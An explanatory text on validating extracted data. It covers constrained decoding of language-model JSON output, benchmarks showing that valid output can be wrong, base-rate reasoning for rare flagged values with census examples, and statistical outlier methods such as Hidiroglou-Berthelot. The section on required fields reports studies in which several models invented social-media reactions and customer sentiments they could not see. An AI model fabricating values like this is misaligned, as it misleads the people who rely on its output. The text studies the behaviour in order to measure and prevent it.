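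The invoice fails the tax rule because 20 percent of €480 is €96. Changing only the tax to €96 would break the total, and changing the net amount would break its match with quantity and price. The smallest repair is to change two values, the tax to €96 and the total to €576. The program has replaced two accurate figures with false ones, and the company will overpay by €72. The altered invoice satisfies every rule and looks the same as an ordinary one at the standard rate.

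A better hard rule compares the tax with all the rates in force on the invoice date, and a soft rule can flag any rate that is unusual for the supplier. The list of rates needs start and end dates, since governments change rates. The hard rule must also allow for invoices that mix goods taxed at different rates, because the tax on such an invoice need not match any single rate.

### Constrained decoding

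Unlike the checks described so far, which run on finished values, constrained decoding applies rules while a language model is still writing. Companies use it to make outputs, usually in the common data format JSON, fit a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the values each accepts.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position, it assigns a probability to every token it knows. Constrained decoding then adds two steps before the choice is made:

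1. Mask: set the probability of every token that would break the schema at this point to zero.
2. Renormalise: divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Sample: choose a token from those that remain, then repeat the process for the next position.

Suppose a schema accepts only "20" or "5" as the tax rate, and the rate on the scanned page is smudged. The model gives "unreadable" a probability of 80 percent, "20" 12 percent, "5" 3 percent and everything else 5 percent. The mask leaves only "20" and "5", which total 15 percent, and renormalising raises them to 80 percent and 20 percent. The database will probably receive "20", with no sign that the model's most probable answer was "unreadable".

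*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves when this helps. If *P* is the model's original probability of writing the correct answer, its probability under the constraint is *P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ), where each *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. No *Z* can exceed 1, so the chance of a correct answer stays the same or rises. In the example, if the true rate is 20 percent, its chance rises from 12 to 80 percent. But the proof requires the schema to allow the correct answer. If the invoice is for exempt goods, the true rate is 0, which the schema excludes, so the model cannot answer correctly.

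A schema is therefore a set of hard rules and needs the same test for hidden assumptions. Its mistakes are also harder to notice. If a schema allowed only "20", the system would record the book invoice at 20 percent, and no check on the tax rate would flag it, because the output would follow the rule. It is safer to have the schema check only form, such as whether the rate is a number, and have a validator flag unexpected values.

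### Valid outputs with wrong content

OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* promises that a model will not omit a required field or give a value outside a schema's fixed list, but it does not promise that a valid value will be correct.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how often this happens in small models that can run on a phone or laptop. In the main test, three models answered simple puzzles with known answers. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, 61.5 percent of outputs fitted the schema and 19.7 percent of answers were correct. With constrained decoding, all outputs fitted the schema, but only 11.0 percent of answers were correct. The share of outputs that fitted the schema but gave a wrong answer rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent. However, one of the three models became more accurate.

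Ray then had one model turn 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. All the entries fitted the schema with or without the constraint, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5 percent without it to 48.0 percent with it. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became a 180-minute meeting. A calendar program would accept that entry, and so would a range check, because some meetings last three hours. Only a comparison with the original request would catch the error.

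Researchers disagree about how much of these losses constrained decoding causes. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it accounted for only 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when asked for a format. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found nearly the opposite pattern on school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON had small effects, some positive, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.3 points, depending on the model.

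Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the apparent losses to comparisons that also changed the prompt or the output format. When they kept both the same, constrained models did as well as unconstrained ones or better. That explanation fits the calendar test less well, because both versions required the same entry. A possible reason for the difference is that the proof concerns one exact sequence of tokens. If a schema enforces spacing or a field order that the model wouldn't have used, it excludes the model's usual way of writing the correct answer. The results vary so much between models that a company should test its own model with its own schema. It can also let the model work out the answer in ordinary text before converting it to the required format, which recovered most of the lost accuracy in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

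Validity is a poor substitute for accuracy. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on extracting data from 35 PDF documents. On sports results, 90 percent of the outputs were valid, but only 12.5 percent of the fields passed. The 12.5 percent figure exaggerates the problem, because a whole list of athletes could fail over its structure even when most of the values in it were right.

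In that study, the providers' own constrained modes lowered the share of valid outputs from 51 to 37 percent, partly because all the providers rejected the schema for résumés. One model's pass rate on credit agreements also fell, from 86.9 to 70.0 percent.

Later systems do much better on similar work. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate benchmark of the same name, made by the company LlamaIndex from 370 business documents. LlamaIndex's own product scored highest, at 95.6 percent, and a coding agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 93.6 percent. Some models still did much worse on long documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9 percent on short documents and 27.9 percent on long ones.

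Tool calls, which models use to run other programs, give the clearest evidence that output can have a valid form and still be wrong. Verma checked whether models chose the right function and gave it the right arguments. Without schema enforcement, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid calls every time, and about 55 percent of their calls were correct. Enforcing the schema changed that share by 0.0 points. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5 to 100 percent, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0 to 57.5 percent. That rise probably came from calls that had been right in substance but badly formatted.

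*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) shows which errors a schema can repair. Two small models wrote prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. With constrained decoding, they wrote 4.98, and every value was correct. Another task required a web search and then an email. One model produced only the search, and constrained decoding did not add the email because the schema accepted a single action. A different model produced both, but the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

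### Required fields and invented values

A schema can also require a fact that the document does not contain. When OpenAI introduced its structured mode in August 2024, the software developer Simon Willison noted that every field had to be listed as required. A required field can still accept "null", the JSON value for nothing, but only if the schema's author allows it. Otherwise the model has to supply a value or fail to complete the output.

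Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed thirteen models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies and asked them to describe how people had reacted. The models could not see the text of any reply, so any description of the replies was invented. They answered in ordinary prose, in a form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or null, or in a form that required an answer.

| Model | Invented a reaction in prose | In a form with a way out | In a form without one |
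|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost always answered honestly when the form allowed it, so the form caused its inventions in the last column. Ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction every time the form required one. Claude Opus 4.8 usually refused to fill in the form instead, which is honest but will stop a program that expects valid JSON.

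The type of field also mattered. In a second test, Usman gave models support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment from the fixed list, such as "frustrated", in all 20 cases. It never invented a customer quote, because the text field let it write "no quote available". With the transcripts included, the four commercial models in this test filled in every required field correctly, so the inventions came from missing evidence rather than a general inability to do the task.

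Invented values are a known problem in document extraction too. Zhang and colleagues call filling in blank fields the characteristic failure on dense forms, and their benchmark gives credit for correctly leaving a field null. Ferguson and colleagues score invented values for empty fields separately from omitted real values, because inventing a value adds false information rather than losing true information.

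Every required field therefore needs a way to record that the value is absent or unreadable, but the table shows that this is not always enough. In Usman's tests, five open-weight models under constrained decoding could output "insufficient evidence" or null at any time, but they never did so for the fields that described the reaction.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, found a related problem with tool calls when a request needed no tool and the correct answer was "None". A model constrained to a list of allowed answers cannot answer "None" if the list omits it. Lee's list included it, but in four of six combinations of model and language, constrained models still gave the correct "None" less often than unconstrained ones. The largest drop was 29.5 percentage points.

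Before relying on a schema, a company can run invoices that have no purchase order number through the system and count how often it returns one anyway. Most of the invented numbers will have the right format, so a check on format alone will accept them. Requiring the number to be in the company's list of orders will catch many of them, but a model may also copy a real order number from elsewhere on the page. To catch that, the validator has to compare the order itself with the invoice.

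## Estimating how many flagged rare values are real

The amounts alone were not enough to establish whether the €19,200 carton order was genuine. But a company that processes many invoices can estimate what share of such unusually large totals are real, and that share should affect how the company treats the next one.

### Base rates and error rates

The share depends on three rates. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all invoices that are enormous. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of enormous invoices that the system fails to report as enormous. The error rate, *e*, is the share of ordinary invoices that the system reports as enormous.

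Out of *N* invoices, *pN* are enormous, and the system correctly reports *p*(1 − *m*)*N* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are ordinary, and the system misreports (1 − *p*)*eN* of those. Dividing the real reports by all the reports cancels *N* and gives

share of reports that are real = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*e*]

Suppose a company receives 100,000 invoices, of which 50 are enormous, and the system reports all 50 correctly, so *m* is 0. The share of invoices flagged as enormous that really are then depends on how often the system misreads an ordinary invoice as an enormous one.

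| Ordinary invoices misread as enormous | False reports | Real reports | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 300 | 50 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 50 | 83% |

The reported value and the rule that flags it are the same in both rows, but the flag calls for a different response. At 3 errors in 1,000, an enormous total is probably a misreading, so the company should have the page read again before contacting anyone. At 1 in 10,000, the total is probably right, so it makes sense to ask whoever placed the order. Automatically replacing flagged totals with the supplier's usual amount would be a mistake at either rate, because it would falsify 50 correct totals. It would be a much worse mistake at the lower rate, where it would remove only 10 errors instead of 300.

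A quick way to judge a flag is to compare the error rate *e* with the base rate *p*. If they are equal and the system misses nothing, about half the reports are real. Even an error rate as low as 3 in 1,000 is six times the base rate of 5 in 10,000, so most reports would be errors.

The miss rate matters less here. If the system missed 10 of the 50 enormous invoices, the share of reports that are real would fall only from 14 to 12 percent, or from 83 to 80 percent. But a high miss rate is still harmful, because missed invoices are never flagged. A model that tends to turn unusual figures into ordinary ones might report only 20 of the 50, and the other 30 would pass as normal invoices.

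The base rate should not come from the system's own reports. At 3 errors in 1,000, the system reports about 350 enormous invoices, or 0.35 percent. Someone who took that for the base rate would calculate that 54 percent of the reports were real, when the true figure is 14 percent. If *r* is the share of invoices that the system reports as enormous, the formula can be rearranged to remove the expected errors:

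*p* = (*r* − *e*) / (1 − *m* − *e*)

If the result is negative, the estimate of *e* is too high for these invoices, or *r* is low by chance.

### Teenage widowers in the 1950 census

In *The Case of the Indians and the Teen-Age Widows* (1962), Ansley Coale and Frederick Stephan of Princeton University described a case where errors far outnumbered the real members of a rare group. The tables of the 1950 US census listed 1,670 widowed boys aged 14. A boy of that age can be a widower, so no hard rule would exclude one. But the counts were suspicious because they fell with age, to 1,475 at 15, 1,175 at 16 and only 630 at 19. They should have risen, since older men have had more time to marry and lose a wife.

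The tables also listed 565 widows aged 14, about a third of the number of widowers. Young widows normally outnumber young widowers, because fewer men than women are married at that age. *Effect of marital status on death rates. Part 1* (2015) reports 6,448 widows and 2,081 widowers aged 15 to 19 in 1980.

The Census Bureau recorded each person's answers as holes in a card, with one column per code or digit. Coale and Stephan traced the young widowers to a few cards whose holes were one column too far to the right. On these cards, the code for "male", which was 1, landed in the column for the first digit of age. The real first digit moved into the second digit's column, so a man in his forties became a boy of 14 and a man in his fifties became a boy of 15. The last digit of his age moved into the column for marital status, where some digits meant "widowed". The number of young widowers fell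 with age because there were fewer men in their seventies, who became 17, than men in their forties. The same error created false Native Americans, the "Indians" of the title, when the code for a child of the household landed in the column for race.

Very few cards had this fault. But the census covered about 150 million people, including millions of men in their forties and hardly any real widowers aged 14, so even a tiny error rate was large compared with the base rate of such widowers.

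Young widows and widowers are still hard to count. Kreider and Lofquist (2015), in *Matching survey data with administrative records*, use them as an example of a general problem with small groups. A 2012 survey put the number of widowed people aged 15 to 29 at about 49,000. If just 0.1 percent of older widowed people mistakenly gave an age under 30, they would add roughly 15,000 to that group while lowering the count of older widowed people by only 0.1 percent.

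### Same-sex couples in the 2010 census

Some opposite-sex couples look like same-sex couples in the data because someone ticked the wrong box. This problem was separate from the Census Bureau's relabelling of spouses. Scanners can also misread a correct mark. O'Connell and Feliz began to suspect such errors because the 2010 census counted 901,997 same-sex couples, 52 percent more than the American Community Survey found in the same year.

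The census and the survey used similar forms for people who replied by post, but different methods for households that did not reply. Census interviewers visited these households with a paper form laid out as a grid, which made it easy to mark the wrong box. The survey's interviewers used computers, which prompted them to verify the answers if they recorded two spouses of the same sex.

States from Georgia to New Mexico had above-average shares of households with same-sex spouses, although all of them prohibited same-sex marriage. Interviewers had used the paper grid for an unusually large share of same-sex couples in much of the South.

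O'Connell and Feliz had no second record of each person's sex, so they used first names as evidence. For every name in a state, they calculated an index:

index = 1,000 × (number of people with the name recorded as male) / (number recorded as male or female)

An index of 20 means that 2 percent of the people with that name were recorded as male. The researchers assumed an error if a person recorded as male had a name with an index of 50 or less, or if a person recorded as female had one of 950 or more. In Texas, for example, the census counted 31,763 male couples. In 9,351 of them (29 percent), at least one partner had a name that nearly always belonged to women. Removing such couples across the country gave these estimates:

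| Type of couple | Reported as same-sex | Estimate after removing likely errors | Share of reports probably wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried partners | 552,620 | 514,735 | 7% |
| Spouses | 349,377 | 131,729 | 62% |
| All | 901,997 | 646,464 | 28% |

About 3 in every 1,000 opposite-sex couples were mistakenly recorded as same-sex on the postal forms, and about 10 in 1,000 on the interviewers' forms. These rates were similar for married and unmarried couples, but 62 percent of the reported same-sex spouses were probably errors, compared with only 7 percent of the reported same-sex unmarried partners. This is because the country's 56.5 million opposite-sex married couples produced far more false reports than its 6.8 million opposite-sex unmarried couples, and there were fewer real same-sex spouses than real same-sex unmarried partners.

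The base rate also explains differences between states. In Massachusetts, which had been marrying same-sex couples for six years, errors made up a relatively low share of reported same-sex spouses because more same-sex couples had married. The error rate for married couples on postal forms there was still 2.7 in 1,000, slightly above the national rate of 2.4.

The name index cannot detect a wrong answer from someone called Kelly or Morgan, and it contains no value for a name that fewer than ten people in the state share. O'Connell and Feliz left couples with such names in the count, so they probably missed some errors. They would also have removed a real male couple if one of the men had a name that is nearly always female. They chose a strict cut-off to limit such mistakes, but raising it from 50 to 100 would have removed only another 437 male couples in Texas.

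Their estimate for the 2000 census is weaker because they did not compare names and answers in that year's records. They assumed that people had made errors at the same rate as in 2010 and subtracted the expected errors from each state's count. This reduced the national count of same-sex spouses from 253,377 to 44,338, which would mean that 83 percent of the reports were wrong. In six states, including Iowa and Wisconsin, the expected errors exceeded the number of couples reported. An error rate measured in one setting can therefore produce an impossible estimate in another, even when the forms are similar.

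### A later check against Social Security records

Kreider and Lofquist tested the name method by linking the census to Social Security records, which include each person's sex. They found usable records for both partners in 57.5 million couples, about 91 percent of the total. Of the couples reported as same-sex spouses, 73 percent were opposite-sex couples in the Social Security records. The share was 67 percent for postal forms and 87 percent for the interviewers' forms. Among couples reported as same-sex unmarried partners, the share was 7 percent, the same as the estimate from names.

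For people in reported same-sex marriages, clearly female names matched the sex in Social Security records 98 percent of the time, and clearly male names matched 97 percent of the time. But the name index could not classify the names of 15 percent of these people, which may explain why it found fewer errors among spouses. If 73 percent of the reports were wrong and the index could classify only 85 percent of the mismarked partners, it would find errors in about 62 percent of the couples, which is what O'Connell and Feliz estimated. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two studies did not cover exactly the same couples.

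The Social Security records also have errors. The researchers had no Social Security numbers from the census, so they matched people by details such as name, address and age, and some matches were probably wrong. In about 1 percent of couples, at least one partner's recorded sex had changed over time, because of a correction, a transition or a new clerical error.

These small error rates can also inflate the count of same-sex couples. The linked records showed about 373,000 same-sex married couples, but only about 84,000 of them had reported themselves as such in the census. The other 288,000 or so had reported being opposite-sex couples. Kreider and Lofquist examined similar couples in the American Community Survey and found that only about 3 percent of the partners had first names that conflicted with their reported sex. They concluded that most were probably not same-sex couples. Treating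 the Social Security records as correct in every case would therefore have produced another inflated count.

A respondent's other answers can help identify false reports. In the survey, householders in reported same-sex marriages were 57 years old on average where Social Security records contradicted the report, and 46 where the records agreed. Those with contradicted reports were also more likely to own their home without a mortgage (33 percent against 13). In both respects they looked more like people in opposite-sex marriages. Similarly, a company can check an enormous invoice total against the quantity and unit price.

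### Measuring the error rate of an AI system

To use the formula for an AI system, a company needs the error rate for the particular value, and overall accuracy is a poor substitute. One system might misread 2 percent of totals, but nearly always by confusing digits in a way that keeps the amount close to normal. Another might misread only 0.5 percent but produce far more enormous totals, because it mostly drops decimal points. The chance of an error also depends on the size of the reported amount, so one rate for all "enormous" invoices is only a starting point.

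The most direct way to measure *e* is to run the system on ordinary invoices whose correct totals are known and count how many it reports as enormous. The test has to be large, because if the true rate were 3 in 1,000, a test on 1,000 ordinary invoices would show no such errors about 5 percent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05). So finding no errors in 1,000 invoices doesn't safely rule out a rate at which only 14 percent of the reports are real. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 ordinary invoices with no such errors.

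Checking a random sample of flagged invoices against the documents takes much less work. If 14 out of 100 are real, the company has a direct estimate of the share, with a margin of about 7 percentage points either way. It can then calculate the error rate. If there are 350 flags, about 300 are false, or about 3 for every 1,000 of the 99,950 ordinary invoices.

An average can hide large differences between types of document, as it would have with the two census forms. Suppose 80,000 of the invoices are digital files, where the system makes the error once in 10,000, and 20,000 are scans, where it makes it once in 100. Suppose also that enormous invoices are equally common in both groups.

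| Type of invoice | Real reports | False reports | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital files | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| Scans | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| All | 50 | 208 | 19% |

A reviewer who relied on the overall figure of 19 percent would be too suspicious of the digital files and too trusting of the scans. Base rates also differ between suppliers, since a construction supplier may send a very large invoice every month while a window cleaner may never send one.

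The company also has to measure again when it changes the model, because a better model makes the same surprising output more credible. If a new model cuts the error rate from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a reported total of €19,200 goes from probably wrong to probably right. A validator that automatically rejected such totals would have stopped six errors for every real invoice it blocked with the old model, but with the new one it would block five real invoices for every error it stopped.

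Reducing errors may still leave most of the reported rare values wrong. In 2008, the Census Bureau changed the layout of the American Community Survey's form and improved its processing. The number of reported same-sex spouses fell from 341,000 in 2007 to about 150,000, and O'Connell and Feliz attribute the drop to fewer errors in the answers on sex. Yet when Kreider and Lofquist checked the 2010 survey against Social Security records, 57 percent of the couples reported as same-sex spouses were opposite-sex couples in those records.

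## Setting bounds for unlikely numbers

The calculations about enormous invoices didn't define "enormous". A company has to decide how large a total must be to be flagged as unusual. A single cut-off doesn't distinguish a total 3 times the usual amount from one 40 times the usual amount if both exceed it. Survey statisticians have developed better ways to set bounds, including a method that estimates the probability that each value is an error.

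### Fixed ranges and ratio rules

The simplest soft rule is a fixed range, such as a limit of €10,000 per invoice. It works badly when suppliers differ in size. It will flag a builder's usual €250,000 invoice every month but miss an error that turns a window cleaner's €400 bill into €4,000.

A ratio rule sets bounds on the ratio between two related values. *Simultaneous Edit-Imputation for Continuous Microdata* (Kim, Cox and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a firm's yearly wages divided by its number of employees, which an agency might require to be between $1,000 and $1,000,000. A company can use the same kind of rule to compare an invoice with the supplier's previous one.

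Some limits on ratios follow from arithmetic. In *Statistical Methods for Developing Ratio Edit Tolerances for Economic Data*, Thompson and Sigman (1999) of the Census Bureau note that yearly hours per employee cannot exceed 8,784, the number of hours in a leap year. A firm's annual payroll cannot be less than its first-quarter payroll, so the ratio of annual to first-quarter payroll must be at least 1. But when they calculated bounds for this ratio from past data, the lower bound was as low as 0.85, which would have let some impossible ratios through. Where arithmetic sets a limit, it should override the statistical bound.

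Most ratios have no such limit, so the bounds have to come from past values. A common method uses the quartiles, *Q*₁ and *Q*₃, which are the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. It flags anything below *Q*₁ − *k*(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) or above *Q*₃ + *k*(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁). A few extreme values hardly move the quartiles, whereas one enormous error can inflate the average and standard deviation so much that it falls inside bounds based on them. Thompson and Sigman had good results with *k* = 3 on manufacturing data, but some other industries needed *k* = 4.

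People often set bounds too tightly. In a monthly survey of wages and employment, Statistics Sweden accepted only changes of up to 10 percent from the month before. Leopold Granquist reports in the United Nations volume that revised checks with much wider bounds cut the number of flags by about half without lowering quality. After a later test, Granquist advised placing a bound as close as possible to the first outlier, rather than near the main body of the data.

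Even a well-placed ratio rule doesn't suit firms of every size, because small firms' figures fluctuate more than large firms' do. In *Scaling behavior in economics*, Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues found that the standard deviation of growth among US manufacturing companies between 1974 and 1993 was proportional to sales to the power of about −0.2. A company with 1,000 times the sales of another therefore had about a quarter of the standard deviation (1,000^−0.2 ≈ 0.25).

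Thompson and Ozcoskun (2007) explain in *An Empirical Investigation into Macro Editing* that applying the same bounds to every unit flags too many small units and too few large ones. Suppose a rule accepts any invoice between half and double the previous one. It flags a window cleaner's bill that rises by €300, from €100 to €400, but accepts a builder's bill that falls by €90,000, from €250,000 to €160,000, because the ratio is 0.64.

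### The Hidiroglou-Berthelot method

In 1986 the statisticians Hidiroglou and Berthelot published a method that takes size into account. It has four steps:

1. Ratio: divide each unit's value this period by its value last period, to get *r*.
2. Centre: find the median ratio, *r*ₘ. If *r* is at least *r*ₘ, let *s* = *r*/*r*ₘ − 1. If *r* is smaller, let *s* = 1 − *r*ₘ/*r*.
3. Size: calculate the score *E* = *s* × (the larger of the two values)^*U*, where *U* is between 0 and 1.
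4. Bounds: find the median score *E*ₘ and the quartiles *E*₁ and *E*₃. Flag any score below *E*ₘ − *C* × *d*₁ or above *E*ₘ + *C* × *d*₃. Here *d*₁ is the larger of *E*ₘ − *E*₁ and |*A* × *E*ₘ|, and *d*₃ is the larger of *E*₃ − *E*ₘ and |*A* × *E*ₘ|.

The second step treats increases and decreases alike. In plain ratios, all decreases fall between 0 and 1, while increases have no upper limit. After the transformation, a ratio twice the median has an *s* of 1, and a ratio half the median has an *s* of −1. Centring on the median also allows for general changes. If all suppliers raise their prices by 10 percent, the median ratio is 1.1 and no supplier stands out.

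The exponent *U* controls how much size affects the score. At 0 it has no effect, while at 0.5 a supplier whose bills are 100 times larger gets 10 times the score for the same relative change. *C* sets the width of the bounds. *A*, usually 0.05, is meant to keep the bounds from becoming too narrow when most scores are nearly the same.

The table applies the method to eleven suppliers, with *U* = 0.5 and *C* = 10. The median ratio is 1.

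| Supplier | Last month | This month | *r* | *s* | *E* | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | €250,000 | €160,000 | 0.64 | −0.56 | −281.3 | Yes |
| Printer | €900 | €720 | 0.80 | −0.25 | −7.5 | No |
| Courier | €3,600 | €3,420 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −3.2 | No |
| Florist | €400 | €360 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −2.2 | No |
| Caterer | €2,500 | €2,400 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −2.1 | No |
| Security | €1,600 | €1,600 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | No |
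| Stationer | €380 | €400 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 1.1 | No |
| Electricity | €9,000 | €10,000 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 11.1 | No |
| Fuel | €2,000 | €2,500 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 12.5 | No |
| Window cleaner | €100 | €400 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 60.0 | No |
| Cartons | €480 | €19,200 | 40.00 | 39.00 | 5,404.0 | Yes |

The quartiles of the eleven scores are the third from each end, −3.2 and 12.5, and the median is 0. The bounds are therefore about −32 and 125, and the method flags the builder and the carton order. If *U* were 0, the scores would equal *s* and the bounds would be −1.1 and 2.5. The method would then flag the window cleaner and accept the builder, as the simple ratio rule did.

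*A* has no effect here because the median score is 0. This is typical, since the second step centres the scores around zero. *A* therefore gives little protection when many suppliers charge the same amount every month, as with rent or subscriptions. If more than a quarter of the ratios are identical, a quartile can equal the median, and the method may then flag tiny changes. Hidiroglou and a colleague suggested in 2018 using the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of the quartiles to remedy this, according to R Documentation's *Hidiroglou-Berthelot procedure for detecting outliers with periodic data*, a guide to statistical software.

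No value of *C* suits all data. According to R Documentation's *Detection of outliers using the Hidiroglou-Berthelot (HB) method*, 4 and 7 are common choices, values above 40 are possible, and another program's default is 20. A value that works well one year may also work poorly in another. Thompson and Ozcoskun applied the method to industry totals from a yearly survey of capital spending, where they knew which totals had needed large corrections. In the 2002 data for one ratio, raising *C* from 10 to 20 increased the hit rate from 69 to 100 percent, while the share of errors missed rose only from 52 to 57 percent. In the 2005 data, the same change lowered the hit rate from 33 to 31 percent and raised the share missed from 54 to 69 percent.

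In the United Nations volume, Eiwor Hoglund Davila of Statistics Sweden tested the method on 1,549 monthly figures for deliveries by businesses. The office's regular procedure had changed 38 of them. With *U* = 0.4 and *C* = 41, the method flagged 28 figures, including only 9 of the 38. But those 9 accounted for 99.7 percent of the total amount of the office's changes, and many of the errors the method missed were tiny.

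The choice of *U* mattered a great deal in this test. With *U* = 0.3, the method flagged 25 figures and caught 7 errors, which accounted for only 42.7 percent of the change. Nearly all the difference came from one business, whose January figure was 7,403,131 when it should have been 7,403. Its December figure was 14,648,285, apparently with the same mistake, so the fall of about half looked ordinary. The higher *U* caught the error only because the amount was so large.

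### The probability that a value is an error

*A Contamination Model for Selective Editing*, by Di Zio and Guarnera, describes a method from Italy's statistical office that shows how likely a flagged value is to be wrong, which the Hidiroglou-Berthelot score does not. The method uses the logarithms of the values, so a doubling is the same distance whether the usual amount is €500 or €50,000.

The method assumes that the logs of correct values follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. It also assumes that a small share of values, *p*, are contaminated by an added error, which is normally distributed with mean zero. Contaminated values therefore have the same mean but a larger standard deviation, *ω*, which combines ordinary variation with the error.

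Out of *N* values, *pN* are contaminated and (1 − *p*)*N* are correct. The number of each kind near a particular log value *y* is proportional to the height of its bell curve there. If *f*(*y*) is the height of the curve for correct values and *g*(*y*) the height for contaminated ones, then

probability of error = *p* *g*(*y*) / [*p* *g*(*y*) + (1 − *p*) *f*(*y*)]

This has the same structure as the formula for the share of enormous reports that are real, but it applies to one exact amount. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations between *y* and the mean, (*y* − *μ*)/*σ*. Substituting the equation of the normal curve gives the odds of an error, meaning its probability divided by the probability that the value is correct:

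odds = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *σ*/*ω* × exp[½*z*² (1 − *σ*²/*ω*²)]

Suppose 2 percent of totals contain an error, and the standard deviation is 0.3 for correct values and 1.5 for those with errors. Then *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.0204, *σ*/*ω* is 0.2, and the exponent is 0.48*z*². For a total 3 standard deviations from the usual amount, the odds of an error are 0.0204 × 0.2 × *e*^4.32, or 0.31, which is a probability of 23 percent. At 4 standard deviations, the odds are 8.8 and the probability is 90 percent.

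The carton supplier's usual total is €480. A total 3 standard deviations above that, a log difference of 0.9, is €1,181, and a total 4 standard deviations above is €1,594. A modest increase therefore turns a probably correct total into a probable error. A rule that rejected everything beyond 3 standard deviations would reject many correct totals just beyond that bound.

A company will not know *p*, *μ*, *σ* and *ω* in advance, so Di Zio and Guarnera's software estimates them by repeating two steps until the estimates barely change. It first uses the current estimates to calculate each value's probability of being an error. It then updates the estimates, giving less weight to values that are more likely to be errors. The new *p* is the average of the error probabilities.

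The researchers tested the method on labour costs from a survey of 5,399 Italian firms, which they assumed to be correct. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 firms each and planted errors in them. They multiplied 1 percent of the figures by 1,000, replaced 2 percent with the number 1 and swapped two digits in another 4 percent. With these errors, the estimated total was typically off by more than ten times its true value.

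The researchers aimed to review enough firms to bring the expected error in the total below 1 percent. Using the probability of error, the method selected 2.4 percent of the firms, and correcting those reduced the typical error to 0.6 percent. When the researchers ignored that probability and considered only the size of each possible error, they had to select 61 percent of the firms. The difference is strong evidence for using the probabilities, even though the planted errors did not follow a normal distribution. But the test is weaker evidence about real data, where some of the "correct" outliers may be errors and the errors may be harder to spot.

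It also helps to keep the probability instead of reducing it to "suspicious" or "not suspicious". Burakauskaitė and Nekrašaitė-Liegė (2022), in *Selective Editing Using Contamination Model*, compared the two approaches on a quarterly survey of service companies in Lithuania and found that keeping the probability made selecting records more efficient.

### When true values have heavier tails

The probabilities above depend on the assumption that correct values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which values far from the mean are extremely rare. If correct values fall far from the mean more often than this (a distribution with "heavier tails"), the model will treat rare but correct values as errors.

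Business data often have heavier tails than a bell curve. Amaral and colleagues found that the logs of growth rates formed a tent shape, with a sharper peak and more extreme values than a bell curve, and that the tails were somewhat heavier than even the tent's. In *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024) report that about one in a thousand yearly changes at listed US companies multiplied or divided sales by more than 150. Such a change would be nearly impossible if growth were normally distributed. Adjusting for how much each company's sales usually vary did not remove the heavy tails.

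Some of those extremes may be mistakes in the database, but Thompson and Sigman found the same problem in data that the Census Bureau had reviewed. Across twelve ratios in a survey of manufacturers, an average of 2.7 percent of the good values lay more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, compared with the 0.3 percent expected under a normal distribution. The researchers had estimated the standard deviation with a method that limits the influence of extreme values.

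The table shows how much this can matter. The 2 percent error share and both standard deviations are the same as before, but the last column uses the tent shape for correct values.

| Distance from the usual amount | Total, if €480 is usual | Chance of error: bell curve | Chance of error: tent shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | €875 | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | €1,181 | 23% | 12% |
| 4 | €1,594 | 90% | 32% |
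| 5 | €2,151 | 99.8% | 62% |

If the tent shape is right, two thirds of the totals at €1,594 are genuine, yet a company using the bell curve would think nine in ten were errors. Fitting the model to more data will not fix this, because the software sorts values into only two groups and has no labels showing which are wrong. It therefore puts rare genuine values in the error group and raises its estimate of *p*. To test the bell curve, the company has to check some of the suspicious values against the original documents. If far fewer than nine in ten are wrong among values the model gives a 90 percent chance of being errors, the curve's tails are probably too thin.

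The carton order of €19,200 is 12.3 standard deviations above the usual amount. The bell curve gives odds of about 10²⁹ to 1 that it is an error, and even the tent shape gives a probability above 99.9 percent. These figures are absurd for a real order. They result from fitting a curve mostly to ordinary months and then extending it far beyond that data.

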